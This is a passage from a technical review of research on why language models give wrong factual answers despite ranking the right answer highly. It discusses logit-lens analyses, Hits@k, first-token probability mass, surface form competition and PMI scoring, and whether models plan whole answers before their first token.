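Datta and colleagues attribute much of the remaining failure to the last two layers. Using the logit lens, they tracked how much more probable the model's eventual answer was than the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, widened this gap by about 9 percentage points. The last layer's feed-forward part, which processes each position separately, added 8 points, and the previous layer's feed-forward part added 4. In LLaMA 3.2 3B, the last feed-forward part accounted for nearly all the effect,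 about 7.5 points.

This measure may overstate how common suppression is, because Datta and colleagues applied it only to questions the models got wrong. For those questions, the gap must be positive at the end, and it starts near zero if the early layers give every count a low probability. The gap can also widen because a layer raises the wrong answer without lowering the right one. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered "1", so its last layers may mainly add a fixed preference for "1".

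Lowering a token's logit can also help a model choose the correct answer. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tested models on choices between a correct name and a wrong one that the text had repeated. In models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, it identified an attention head that lowered the repeated name's logit. Replacing the head's output with its average weakened the preference for the correct name. A researcher who saw only the falling logit could mistake this correction for the loss of an answer. Oliver's Notes' *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge* recommends a causal test. If a component suppresses the right answer, removing it should make that answer more probable.

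*Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) studied requests that contain a factual error, which models sometimes correct and sometimes leave alone. The hidden states for the error were almost the same in both cases, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer. The study concludes that the models detect the error either way and suppress the correction when they select a response. But similar hidden states are weak evidence of similar knowledge, because Xu's experiments show that a small difference in the right direction at the output can change what a model predicts.

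Other wrong answers form well before the last layers. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) examined 73 sound clips that a model interpreted correctly when given the recording but incorrectly when given its own written caption, which had left out the decisive detail. The wrong concept typically took over at about the depth where right answers first appeared in other cases. Later layers never revised it, so the last layers had no right answer to suppress.

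A model that works partly in English could also compute the right answer but fail to translate it into the language of the question. For the French sentence about the seasons, the answer should be "automne". The English concepts in the middle layers suggest that the model may need to translate its answer, but they correspond to words already in the prompt, so the example doesn't show a translation failing.

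The unembedding can do part of this conversion if the hidden state contains both the concept and the language. Suppose the score for "automne" is the strength of the autumn concept plus the strength of French, and the score for "autumn" is the strength of the same concept plus the strength of English. If the strengths are 2 for autumn, 1 for French and 0 for English, "automne" gets 3 and "autumn" gets 2. If the layers instead supply 0 for French and 1 for English, the scores are reversed, and the model writes the right season in the wrong language. The unembedding works the same way in both cases, so the error comes from the layers that failed to signal French.

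## How often does the right answer start near the top of the ranking and still lose?

When a model answers a factual question wrongly, the first token of the right answer is often among its highest-ranked candidates, but there appears to be no reliable published figure for how often. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* is the most direct attempt to measure this, but its test for a match is so loose that an unknown share of the matches are accidental. Better evidence comes from experiments that make a model start its answer with a particular token and then check the answer it writes.

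### The Hits@k measure

For each question, the researchers took the model's k highest-scoring tokens at the start of its answer. They counted a hit if any of these tokens shared three or more consecutive characters with the right answer. Hits@k is the share of questions with a hit.

The experiments covered nine models from the Llama, Qwen2 and Mistral families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from DBpedia (facts extracted from Wikipedia), the film database IMDB and the book site Goodreads. The instructions in the prompt were to answer in as few words as possible and to say "unsure" if the model didn't know.

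The main text of the paper gives Llama 3 8B a score of 17.2% at k = 1 and 57.9% at k = 5 on DBpedia. Its more detailed results divide the questions by how common their subjects are:

| Llama 3 8B on DBpedia | Common | Less common | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with greedy decoding | 9.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| Hits@5 | 48.3% | 42.4% | 36.9% |
| Hits@10 | 61.3% | 55.6% | 49.5% |
| Hits@50 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 76.6% |
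| Hits@100 | 90.5% | 88.1% | 87.1% |

The 57.9% cannot be an average of the three groups, since all three are below 50% at k = 5. It is almost identical to the 57.8% that the larger Llama 3 70B scored on common subjects, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.

### How many hits are accidental?

"Athens" contains the letters "the", so the word "the" anywhere among the top k tokens counts as a hit when the answer is Athens. The word "and" is a hit for Portland, and "University" is a hit for every university. The test also misses right answers that start with a token of one or two characters.

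The scores at k = 1 already include many false hits. With greedy decoding, a hit at k = 1 should usually come with a right answer, but Llama 3 8B had hits on 17.2% of questions and answered at most 9.8% correctly in any group. The model therefore started with a matching token and still gave a wrong answer on at least 7% of questions.

Accidental hits become much more common as k grows. If each token had an independent 2% chance of matching, five tokens would produce a hit on about 10% of questions and 100 tokens would produce one on about 87%. The scores at k = 100 could therefore be mostly accidental. Accidental hits alone would produce a score of 48% at k = 5 only if each token had a 12% chance of matching. That rate is less plausible for random tokens, but the top few tokens tend to fit the type of answer the question asks for, and names of the same type often share words and endings.

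A baseline with wrong answers would separate the two effects. For the question about Washington's capital, researchers could check whether the same top tokens match "Salem" or "Sacramento" instead of "Olympia". Repeating this for every question, with wrong answers of the same type and similar length, would give the rate of accidental hits, c. If the model always has a hit when it knows the answer and otherwise has one at rate c, the share of answers it knows is

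(Hits@k − c) / (1 − c)

For example, with a Hits@100 of 90.5% and a baseline of 80%, this share would be about 53%. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* does not report such a baseline. It argues that hits reflect real knowledge because the gap between hits and accuracy appears in every domain, and because Hits@k ranks the models differently than accuracy does. But accidental matches could also produce both patterns.

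Accidental hits could also explain why Hits@100 falls only from 90.5% for common subjects to 87.1% for rare ones, while accuracy almost halves. If most hits at k = 100 are accidental, the rate should hardly depend on how much the model has learned about the subject. The researchers instead conclude that models store many rare facts that they fail to state.

### Removing "unsure"

A second experiment in the same paper grades complete answers, which avoids the loose match. The researchers removed uninformative tokens from the top of the ranking: empty tokens, tokens that begin with "uns", tokens with fewer than three characters, and stop words such as "the". They then appended the highest-ranked remaining token to the prompt and let the model continue.

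This raised the accuracy of Llama 3 70B from 11.2% to 23.0% on common DBpedia subjects and from 6.0% to 12.7% on rare ones. The effect was much smaller for most other models. On common subjects, Llama 3 8B improved from 9.8% to 13.6% and Mistral-7B from 16.5% to 16.7%.

In these cases a right answer lost to an "unsure" that the prompt had invited. That reply may have correctly reflected that the model was more likely to be wrong than right. A model that has to guess will sometimes guess correctly, so we would also need to know how many "unsure" replies turned into wrong answers, but the paper reports only how many turned into right ones. The filter tries only one alternative token, so it doesn't fully test Hits@5. Still, Llama 3 8B's accuracy is 13.6% and its Hits@5 is 48.3%, so many of the hits may never become right answers.

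### Supplying the right first token

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave models the first token of the right answer and let them write the rest. They tested 16 models with up to 72 billion parameters on three sets of English questions, excluding single-token answers. The hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. For all but the three weakest models, the share was between 40% and 50%.

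The hint worked more often when the right first token had already ranked high. It corrected about two-thirds of errors when that token had ranked second to fifth, but less than a third when it had ranked below 1,000th. A rank in the top five is therefore a fairly good sign that the model can complete the answer.

The hint also gives away part of the answer, since anyone who has heard of Olympia could guess it from "Olymp". The gain was larger when the first token was longer, though a single character still helped. In Russian, where the first token is often one letter, the hint raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by 8.9 percentage points, compared with 20.3 points on English questions from the same multilingual set.

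Sok and colleagues tested whether the models distinguished right answers from wrong ones by comparing correct first tokens with wrong ones that started the same type of answer and had the same initial probability. The models continued the correct ones more confidently. Reasoning in writing before answering also let the model correct most of the errors that the hint corrected. Both results suggest that many of these facts were stored in the model.

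However, accuracy improved little when the researchers searched over possible first characters without using the right answer, because the models ranked their own wrong start above the right one. This fits a recall failure better than a loss in the output layer, because the models could use the fact only once part of the name was in their input.

### What a token's rank reveals

Some tokens rank high only because their rows in the output matrix resemble those of likely tokens. *Correlation and Navigation in the Vocabulary Key Representation Space of Language Models* (Peng, An and Shang, 2025) gives the example of a request for black and white animals. The top token is "P", which leads to "Panda". "Q" and "X" also rank high because single capital letters have similar rows, although few suitable animals start with either letter.

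To measure the effect, the researchers divided Llama 3 8B's vocabulary into 1,024 clusters of tokens with similar rows. For each of 60 requests, such as one for computer scientists, they had the model complete an answer from each first token ranked 11th to 100th. Averaged over the requests' 12 categories, tokens that shared a cluster with a top-ten token led to a right answer 64% of the time, compared with 71% for the other tokens. Yet the tokens that shared a cluster ranked about six places higher on average. In Llama 3 70B, the accuracy gap was larger, at 47% against 67%.

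These requests had many right answers, so the percentages don't apply to questions with only one. But the result is another reason to distrust hits far down the ranking.

The spread of the first-token probabilities is a better guide to whether the model's answer is right. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, take the 100 most probable tokens at the start of the answer, rescale their probabilities to sum to one and calculate

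confidence = 1 − H / ln 100, where H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₁₀₀ ln p₁₀₀)

Confidence is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. With four tokens, ln 4 replaces ln 100. The toy model that gives "Seattle" 0.49 and "Olymp" 0.40 has a confidence of about 0.28. A model that gives one capital 0.97 and three others 0.01 each has a confidence of 0.88.

They compared this score with a method that takes more computation, which samples ten more answers and counts how many agree in meaning with the greedy one. They measured each method by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The average across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of questions was 0.820 for first-token confidence and 0.793 for repeated sampling. First-token confidence was better by a statistically significant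 margin in only three of the six combinations of model and question set, so the two methods are best regarded as about equally good. Sok and colleagues also found that first-token uncertainty predicted errors in all 16 of their models, with AUROCs between about 0.6 and 0.85.

Part of what a probe of correctness detects may therefore be visible in the token probabilities. But low confidence doesn't identify the right answer, and Gabriel and Wang note that the score cannot be expected to catch errors the model makes with high confidence. The score may also be low when most of the probability goes to one answer but is split among several spellings of it.

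Outside researchers can no longer run such checks on most leading closed models. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT is the only frontier family that still returns token probabilities. Claude has never returned them, and Gemini stopped with version 3.1 Pro.

### Trying several first tokens

If the right answer starts near the top of the ranking, continuing from each of the leading first tokens and keeping the best result could recover it. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) continued greedily from each of the top ten first tokens. They chose among the results by the gap in probability between the top two candidates for the tokens of the final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose from 34.8% to 63.2% for PaLM-2 Large and from 9.9% to 25.1% for Mistral-7B.

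These gains came mainly from first tokens that led the model to work through the problem. For example, with greedy decoding, PaLM-2 Large answered that Nicolas Cage was born in an odd year. Starting from its fourth-ranked token, it wrote the year, 1964, and then correctly called it even. "Even" was also its second-ranked first token, but when there are only two possible answers, a high rank for the right one is weak evidence that the model represented it.

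The probability the model assigned to each output did not reliably indicate which one was right. On the first 100 GSM8K problems, choosing the most probable of the ten outputs gave 37% accuracy, compared with 44% for greedy decoding and 72% for the method based on the final answer.

In *GCoT-Decoding*, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy rose from 17.9% to 36.3% on GSM8K but did not improve on questions asking whether a sentence about sports is plausible. They found that high-ranked first tokens often led to nearly identical wrong solutions, while the right solution began with a lower-ranked token. Their method therefore starts its attempts from the tokens ranked 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, and tries alternatives again where the model's confidence drops. It reached 41.7% on GSM8K with Llama 3.1 8B, but did worse than the original method with Mistral-7B.

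In models trained to follow instructions, the first token of a maths solution matters much less. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) forced models to start with each of their top 20 tokens, which were usually openers such as "First" or "Let". In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the 20th-ranked token was about 50,000 times less probable than the top-ranked one, yet starting with it lowered accuracy on GSM8K only from 87.7% to 85.4%. The instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B scored about 96.6% with either token, while its base version fell from 70.0% to 55.3%.

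A likely reason is that instruction-tuned models reason through the problem whatever word they start with, so their first-token ranking mostly reflects style and is the wrong place to look for the answer.

### When a chat model starts with something else

The same problem affects multiple-choice tests, where researchers often compare only the first-token scores of the option letters instead of reading the reply. Suppose a chat model's first token has a 90% probability of being "Sure", 2% of being "C" and 1% of being "A". The test records "C", but after the model writes "Sure, the answer is", its new hidden state may strongly favour "A". The first-token scores can also reflect grammar, since "A" may be the start of "A possible answer".

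*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared these scores with the written answers of six chat models. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, the two differed on 51.4% of questions for Llama 2 7B and 13.2% for Llama 2 70B. On opinion questions, the highest mismatch rate was 66.2%, partly because the models often refused to answer.

On MMLU, Llama 2 7B's written answers were right 41.0% of the time, compared with 34.9% for its first-token choices. So a mismatch between scores and text doesn't imply that the scores contain knowledge the text lacks. The follow-up study *Look at the Text* (2024) also found that written answers changed less than first-token choices when the researchers altered the questions.

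Supplying the opening words of the reply removes much of the mismatch. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) started each reply with a phrase that announced the answer, so that the next token should be an option letter. The share of MMLU questions on which a valid letter ranked first in the whole vocabulary rose from 9.5% to 99.3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 10.7% to 41.2% in Phi-4.

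Without the fixed opening, Llama 3.1 8B ranked the right letter above the other answer letters on 63.1% of questions, but first in the whole vocabulary on only 6.4%. So on more than half of the questions, the right letter lost only to tokens that weren't answers, and the model could still have given it a few words later. With the fixed opening, the right letter ranked above the other letters on 68.4% of questions and first in the whole vocabulary on 64.0%. The opening therefore mostly changed when the model gave its answer and only slightly improved its choice of letter.

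When Sok and colleagues tried a generic opening with Llama 3.1 on open questions, accuracy stayed the same. Their prompts already included example questions with answers, which were probably enough for the model to reply in the right form. In most of the remaining errors, a wrong name ranked above the right one, and only a hint about the name itself corrected them.

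## Can an answer lose because its probability is split among spellings, or go wrong after its first token?

Both can happen, but large instruction-tuned models seem to lose very few answers to splitting alone. More often, they write a correct first token and then continue with a wrong answer. That pattern is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it looks, because the same token can begin many different answers.

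### Competition between wordings

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how splitting affects multiple-choice tests. In one example, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. Such tests are commonly scored by computing the probability of each option as a continuation of the text and counting the most probable one as the model's choice. But if the model gives most of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option, little is left for "whirlpool bath", and "puddle" may score higher. Holtzman and colleagues call the strings that express the same answer its surface forms, and the effect surface form competition.

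A model that writes its own answer doesn't have this problem, because it can write "bathtub" and be right. The competition in this example is a flaw in the test and doesn't keep the model from stating what it knows.

Their correction divides the probability of an option after the question by its probability after a generic prompt, such as a bare announcement that an answer follows:

score = P(option | question) / P(option | generic prompt)

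Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.01 after the question and 0.0001 after the generic prompt, while "puddle" has 0.02 and 0.001. Dividing the first probability by the second gives scores of 100 and 20, so "whirlpool bath" wins even though it is less probable after the question. The logarithm of this ratio is called pointwise mutual information (PMI).

Holtzman and colleagues compared PMI with other scoring methods on 16 test sets, using eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Depending on the model, PMI was best or tied for best on 62% to 87% of the sets. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on the science questions of OpenBookQA from 33.2% to 58.0%. On ARC Easy, another set of science questions, it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%.

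PMI also helps an option that is a rare phrase, whether or not it has synonyms, so these gains don't prove that the right option had been losing probability to its synonyms. To isolate the effect of synonyms, Holtzman and colleagues reversed a set of questions about causes and effects. They scored "the bar closed" as a continuation of "It was 3 AM so", instead of "it was 3 AM" as a continuation of "The bar closed because". The model scores the same string for every option, so no option can lose probability to its own synonyms. In the original direction, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the answer's log-probability from about −16 to −20, making it roughly 55 times less probable. In the reversed direction, both versions scored about −12.

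The reversal removed the sensitivity to wording but did little to improve accuracy. Compared with ordinary scoring of the original questions, accuracy rose for four of the eight models, stayed the same for one and fell for three, including the largest (from 85.2% to 83.6%). If competition had been causing many of the errors, removing it should have helped more consistently.

### Does the correction help?

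Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition could possibly change a model's choice. Let m be the total probability of all the listed options. Everything the model might write instead, synonyms included, then has a total probability of 1 − m. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of the runner-up, the choice would stay the same as long as

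1 − m < P(top option) − P(runner-up)

For example, if "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left for other strings. Adding all of it to "puddle" gives 0.45, which is still less than 0.55.

When the prompt listed the options and included two solved examples, competition could have changed at most 5% of the choices of instruction-tuned models on the three test sets. But giving the options more probability did not reliably raise accuracy. Two of the three models without further tuning, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, were less accurate when the prompt listed the options, although they gave those options far more probability.

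The PMI correction always helped when the prompt left out the options. For the two strongest models, text-davinci-003 and FLAN-T5, it generally lowered accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues also point out that PMI is itself biased against answers that are right for many different questions.

Some tests of models without instruction tuning still use PMI. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, specifies it for three sets of questions. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared PMI with no correction and with dividing an option's log-probability by its number of characters. With models of 2 billion parameters, PMI won 66% of comparisons on how clearly the scores differed from chance, but only 18% on how steadily they rose during training. With three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, its share on the first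 measure fell to 17%. Qian and colleagues recommend dividing by the number of characters.

A more direct approach is to try several wordings of each option. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained English and Spanish models on the same documents, with one set translated from the other. In one comparison on ARC Easy, the English model led by 5.3 percentage points under ordinary scoring, and PMI reduced the lead only to 4.4 points. When the models wrote their own answers, their scores were nearly identical, at 33.1% and 33.2%.

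They then generated up to five paraphrases of each option and scored the option by its most probable wording. Paraphrasing only the right option raised the English models' accuracy on ARC by 8 to 14 points, while paraphrasing only the wrong options lowered accuracy by 12 to 13 points. The gain overstates how much knowledge the original wording had hidden, because any option benefits from having up to six wordings when the others have one.

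Giving every option its best wording changed accuracy only slightly, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it. The English model with 1 billion parameters fell from 72.3% to 70.5% on ARC Easy, while the one with 8 billion rose from 54.4% to 56.7% on the harder ARC Challenge. The English models' lead over the Spanish ones shrank to about half a point or less on all four sets of questions. A particular wording can therefore decide individual questions and distort comparisons between models, but comparing the options at their best wordings reveals little extra knowledge.

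### First-token mass

Spelling matters in a different way when a model writes its own answer, because greedy decoding compares single tokens, not whole answers. Yeom and colleagues measured the effect with the first-token mass of the right answer, which is the total probability of all tokens that can begin it. To find these tokens, they took the names that the dataset accepts for each question, usually 5 to 20, and wrote each name in six ways, with different capitalisation and with or without a leading space. They then collected the first token of every version, which gave 12 to 20 tokens for a typical answer.

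In the earlier example of Saint Basil's Cathedral, greedy decoding chose "Mos", with a probability of 0.312, although "Saint" (0.244), "C" (0.131) and "St" (0.115) had a combined probability of 0.490. If that 0.490 had all been on a single token that began the cathedral's name, greedy decoding would have chosen that token instead.

The example works only if these tokens stand for Saint Basil's. "C" could also begin the Cathedral of Christ the Saviour, another church in Moscow, and "Saint" could begin Saint Isaac's. Without "C", the other two tokens still add up to 0.359, which is more than "Mos" has. But if less than 64% of the 0.490 belongs to Saint Basil's, "Mos" has more probability than the right answer, and combining the spellings would not change greedy decoding's choice.

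Yeom and colleagues tested nine instruction-tuned models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 3,000 short factual questions each. They counted an answer as wrong if it contained none of the accepted names. They called the error a commitment failure if the right answer had a first-token mass of at least 0.2. These failures made up 16% to 47% of each model's wrong answers. The table shows six of the nine models.

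| Instruction-tuned model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Wrong first token | Right first token, wrong continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 81 | 372 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2,117 | 667 (32%) | 128 | 539 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 114 | 663 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 | 317 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,018 | 657 (33%) | 178 | 479 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 | 610 |

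The threshold of 0.2 is somewhat arbitrary. For the largest Llama model, the share falls from 54% at a threshold of 0.1 to 37% at 0.4, but larger models have higher shares at every threshold. The number of commitment failures also rises with model size, even though the total number of wrong answers falls.

Across all nine models, about a fifth of the commitment failures began with a token that could not start any accepted name, as in the cathedral example. In the rest, the model wrote a token that could start the right answer but then gave a different answer, such as "Adam Levine" when the answer was "Adam Smith".

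### Shared first tokens

Suppose that, on a question about Adam Smith, a model gives "Adam" a probability of 0.6. After "Adam", it gives "Levine" 0.7 and "Smith" 0.2. The probabilities of the two complete names are then

P(Adam Levine) = 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

P(Adam Smith) = 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12

"Adam", the first token of "Adam Smith", has a probability of 0.6, but most of that goes to "Adam Levine". The first token's probability is only an upper limit on the probability of the right answer, which could be close to zero.

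When a wrong answer shares its first token with the right one, it also almost always passes the 0.2 threshold. Greedy decoding chose "Adam" because it had the highest probability, and that probability counts towards the first-token mass of "Adam Smith". A model that put nearly all its probability on "Adam Levine" and had never learned anything about Adam Smith would still produce a commitment failure.

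Names that begin with a common word make this worse. If a dataset accepts "The Beatles", the token "The" counts towards the right answer, even when the model is about to write "The Rolling Stones". Yeom and colleagues left out names written entirely in capitals because single capital letters would have matched many unrelated answers. The "C" in the cathedral example shows that such letters can still match. Accidental matches inflate Hits@k for much the same reason.

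Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that when the first token is right and the continuation is wrong, first-token probability does not distinguish belief in the right answer from belief in another answer with the same beginning. This ambiguity affects most of the largest Llama model's commitment failures, which made up 47% of its wrong answers. In 37% of the wrong answers, the first token was right and the continuation was wrong. Only 10% began with a wrong token while the right answer's tokens had a combined probability of at least 0.2. Across the nine models, this stricter share is about 6%. Even in these cases, some of the probability counted for the right answer can belong to other answers, since "C" and "Saint" also begin the names of other cathedrals.

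Comparing the probabilities of complete names would show how close the model came to the right answer. If "Adam Smith" had 0.28 and "Adam Levine" 0.30, it would have come close. If "Adam Smith" had 0.001, the shared first name would be a coincidence. In both cases, the model makes its mistake after "Adam", where it ranks "Levine" above "Smith", and adding up different spellings of Adam Smith's name wouldn't correct that. Supplying the right first token, as Sok and colleagues did, wouldn't help either, because the model has already written that token.

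Some of these answers may not be wrong. Yeom and colleagues checked whether the second token also matched an accepted name. In the largest Llama model, it did in 83% of the wrong answers that began with a right token, or about 30% of all the model's wrong answers. Their examples include "George Washington Carver" for "George Washington" and "New York Times" for "New York". But both contain an accepted name in full, so they would have counted as right under their own grading rule.

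A reply that matches the first two tokens but doesn't contain a whole accepted name could also be a correct answer in a form the dataset doesn't list. For example, a model might write "New York" when the dataset accepts only "New York City". The share of cases with two matching tokens rises from 44% in the smallest Qwen model to 77% in the largest, and from 59% to 83% in the Llama models. Strict grading could therefore account for part of the increase in commitment failures with model size, but finding out how much would require reading the replies.

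### Why splitting fades in large tuned models

Yeom and colleagues compared 128 failures in which the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model got the first token wrong with 840 correct answers. In both groups, the right answer had a first-token mass of at least 0.2. The most probable token that could begin the right answer had an average probability of 0.26 in the failures and 0.78 in the correct answers. They first present this as evidence that the right answer had about as much probability in the failures as in the correct answers, but spread over more spellings.

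Their more detailed analysis doesn't support that reading for this model. The total first-token mass was also about 0.26 in the failures and 0.79 in the correct answers, so the two groups were not well matched. In the median failure, a single token had about 98% of the right answer's first-token mass, which means the right answer usually lost because it had less probability in total.

Part of the difference also follows from how they chose the groups. Any token with a probability above 0.5 ranks first, so when a wrong token ranks first, no right token can be above 0.5, a limit that didn't apply to the correct answers.

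Two ratios distinguish a right answer that loses because its probability is split among spellings from one that would lose anyway. Both use the answer's total first-token probability, summed over the first tokens of all its spellings. The first ratio is the share of this total that belongs to the most probable of those tokens. A low share means that the probability is split among several spellings. The second ratio is the wrong token's probability divided by the total. If it is above 1, the wrong token wins even after we add up every spelling of the right answer.

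In the cathedral example, the ratios are about 0.50 and 0.64, so adding up the spellings would reverse the result. The medians for the largest models look quite different:

| Model | Share on the right answer's top token | Wrong token divided by right answer's total | Failures corrected by grouping tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 0.81 | 1.13 | 5.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.99 | 1.45 | 2.4% |
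| Qwen2.5 72B, base | 0.76 | 1.11 | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, instruction-tuned | 1.00 | 1.65 | 1.8% |

The last column gives the results of a modified decoding rule that groups the 50 most probable tokens by answer, adds up the probabilities in each group and chooses the group with the highest total. In the tuned Llama model, the rule corrected 2.4% of 170 failures, or about four of the model's 1,659 wrong answers. In the tuned Qwen model, it corrected about two out of 1,908. Even in the base models, it corrected fewer than 1% of all wrong answers.

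Perfect grouping of tokens could correct little more than about 1% of the tuned Qwen model's wrong answers. Better grouping might correct more answers because a program may not recognise that "Saint", "C" and "St" can begin the same name. But in 82% of the model's 114 failures, one token already had at least 95% of the right answer's first-token mass, so grouping could add almost nothing. The remaining 18% of failures are about 1% of the model's wrong answers. For the tuned Llama model, the same reasoning gives a limit of roughly 3% to 4% of wrong answers.

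In instruction-tuned models, the winning token gets more probability as the model gets larger. Among failures with a wrong first token, that token's average probability rises from 0.31 in the smallest tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the tuned Llama models. In base models it stays around 0.3 at every size. Yeom and colleagues describe the effect of tuning as sharpening, meaning that tuned models put more probability on one token, whether it is right or wrong.

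We can see how sharpening would hide a split by doubling every logit in the cathedral example. Doubling the logits squares the ratios between probabilities, so the relative weights become

| Token | Original probability | Relative weight after doubling the logits |
|---|---|---|
| Mos | 0.312 | 0.097 |
| Saint | 0.244 | 0.060 |
| C | 0.131 | 0.017 |
| St | 0.115 | 0.013 |

"Saint" now has 66% of the right answer's total instead of 50%. "Mos" has 1.08 times that total instead of 0.64 times, so Saint Basil's no longer comes out ahead when its spellings are added up. Yet greedy decoding writes "Mos" both times, because doubling the logits doesn't change their order. Uniform sharpening would therefore make the split disappear from the measurements without correcting or causing any greedy errors. Real tuning also changes the order of the tokens, so it may have other effects, such as teaching the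 model to use one standard form of each name.

Instruction tuning does not clearly make commitment failures more common, either. With the threshold at 0.2, these failures made up 42% of wrong answers in the largest base Qwen model and 41% in its tuned version, compared with 40% before tuning and 47% after for the largest Llama model. Raising the threshold to 0.4 widens that gap to 20% before tuning and 37% after, as we'd expect if tuning mainly pushes probabilities towards the extremes. Some smaller Qwen base models had almost no commitment failures, but they usually began their replies with a line break, so we can learn little about the answer from their first-token probabilities.

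These results apply to short answers. For replies in full sentences, Yeom and colleagues give conflicting accounts. Their graph of 500 replies shows that just before a model wrote a wrong name, the right answer had an average first-token mass of 0.77. But in an appendix on the same kind of experiment, they describe the mass as close to zero at every step of the wrong replies.

### Does the model choose the whole answer before its first token?

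If a model selected "Adam Levine" before writing "Adam", the state that produced the first token would already contain the later error. If it selected the surname only after writing "Adam", that token might reflect several candidates, and the state that produced it might not clearly favour any of them.

The depth measurements of Gupta and colleagues have been taken as evidence of early planning. The first token of a correctly recalled three-token answer emerged in a later layer than the other two. The first token of a longer answer also emerged later than a one-token answer, around layer 25 compared with layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B, and around layer 25 compared with layer 20 in Llama 3 8B. Gupta and colleagues suggest that longer answers may be harder because the model has to anticipate the tokens that complete them.

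But later tokens may be easier to predict. After "The Statue of Liberty is located in New York", the word "City" is a likely continuation even for a model that hadn't represented it before writing "New". The averages for different positions also come from different sets of prompts. In Pythia-6.9B, they cover 409 prompts for the first token of a three-token answer, 846 for the second and 924 for the third.

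Wrong answers give another reason to doubt that planning the rest of a name takes extra layers. Gupta and colleagues repeated the analysis on replies that named a wrong place or person, using Gemini 2.5 to mark where each name ended. Later tokens still tended to emerge in earlier layers than the first, but the first token of a longer name no longer needed more layers than a single-token name. If planning took extra layers, it should do so for wrong names too. Gupta and colleagues suggest that recalling a wrong fact may take less effort, but the result also fits the simpler view that first tokens are hard because the text has not yet narrowed the choice.

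Yeom and colleagues offer similar evidence based on entropy, which is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability. In the largest tuned Qwen model, when the first two tokens both matched an accepted name, the entropy of the second token averaged only 0.05. They conclude that the model had committed to the whole phrase at its first token. But they measured this entropy after the model had written the first token, so a low value shows that the continuation was obvious by then, not that the model had chosen it beforehand.

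A model can give the first token the right probability without choosing a complete answer. Asked to name a city in California, it might give "San Francisco" a probability of 0.25, "San Diego" 0.20 and "San Jose" 0.10. The probability of "San" should then be 0.55, the sum of the three. The model has to account for all three cities to get this number right, but it doesn't have to choose among them until the next step.

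There is some evidence that hidden states contain information about later tokens. Gupta and colleagues cite several studies of looking ahead, including *Future Lens* (2023), which predicts later tokens from a single hidden state. Such predictions don't by themselves show that the model planned those tokens. A state that strongly favours "New" after a mention of the Statue of Liberty also contains enough information to guess "York", whether or not the model uses it that way.

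In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) found that a model can prepare several answers at once. They asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor, and kept only the lists with three correct answers. They then applied the unembedding to what each layer's attention and feed-forward parts added to the running vector.

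From the middle layers onwards, the feed-forward parts raised the logits of the first tokens of all three answers at every step, even before the model had written the first city. From around layer 28, the attention parts lowered the logits of answers already in the list, and the feed-forward parts reinforced this. A right answer's logit can therefore fall simply because the model has already given that answer.

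This is indirect evidence about planning within a name. Any of the three cities would have been a correct first answer, so the model may have been representing them as alternatives for the current position and not as a plan for the rest of the list. Yan and Jia also tracked only first tokens, so a rise in "San" could not show whether the hidden state also contained "Francisco".

A better test would use questions whose answers share a first token but differ afterwards, such as San Francisco and San Diego. Researchers could train a probe on the hidden state just before "San" to predict which city the model will name. They would also have to show that the model uses this information, because a probe might rely on information from the question that the model doesn't use. If changing the state along the probe's direction made the model write "San Diego" instead of "San Francisco", the hidden state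 would have encoded the choice before the first token.

The depth measurements are compatible with a model that selects its answer in stages. Processing the "Adam" it has already written might lead such a model to favor a different person as the answer, but greedy decoding would not let it replace that token.

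## Do token boundaries change which facts a model states?

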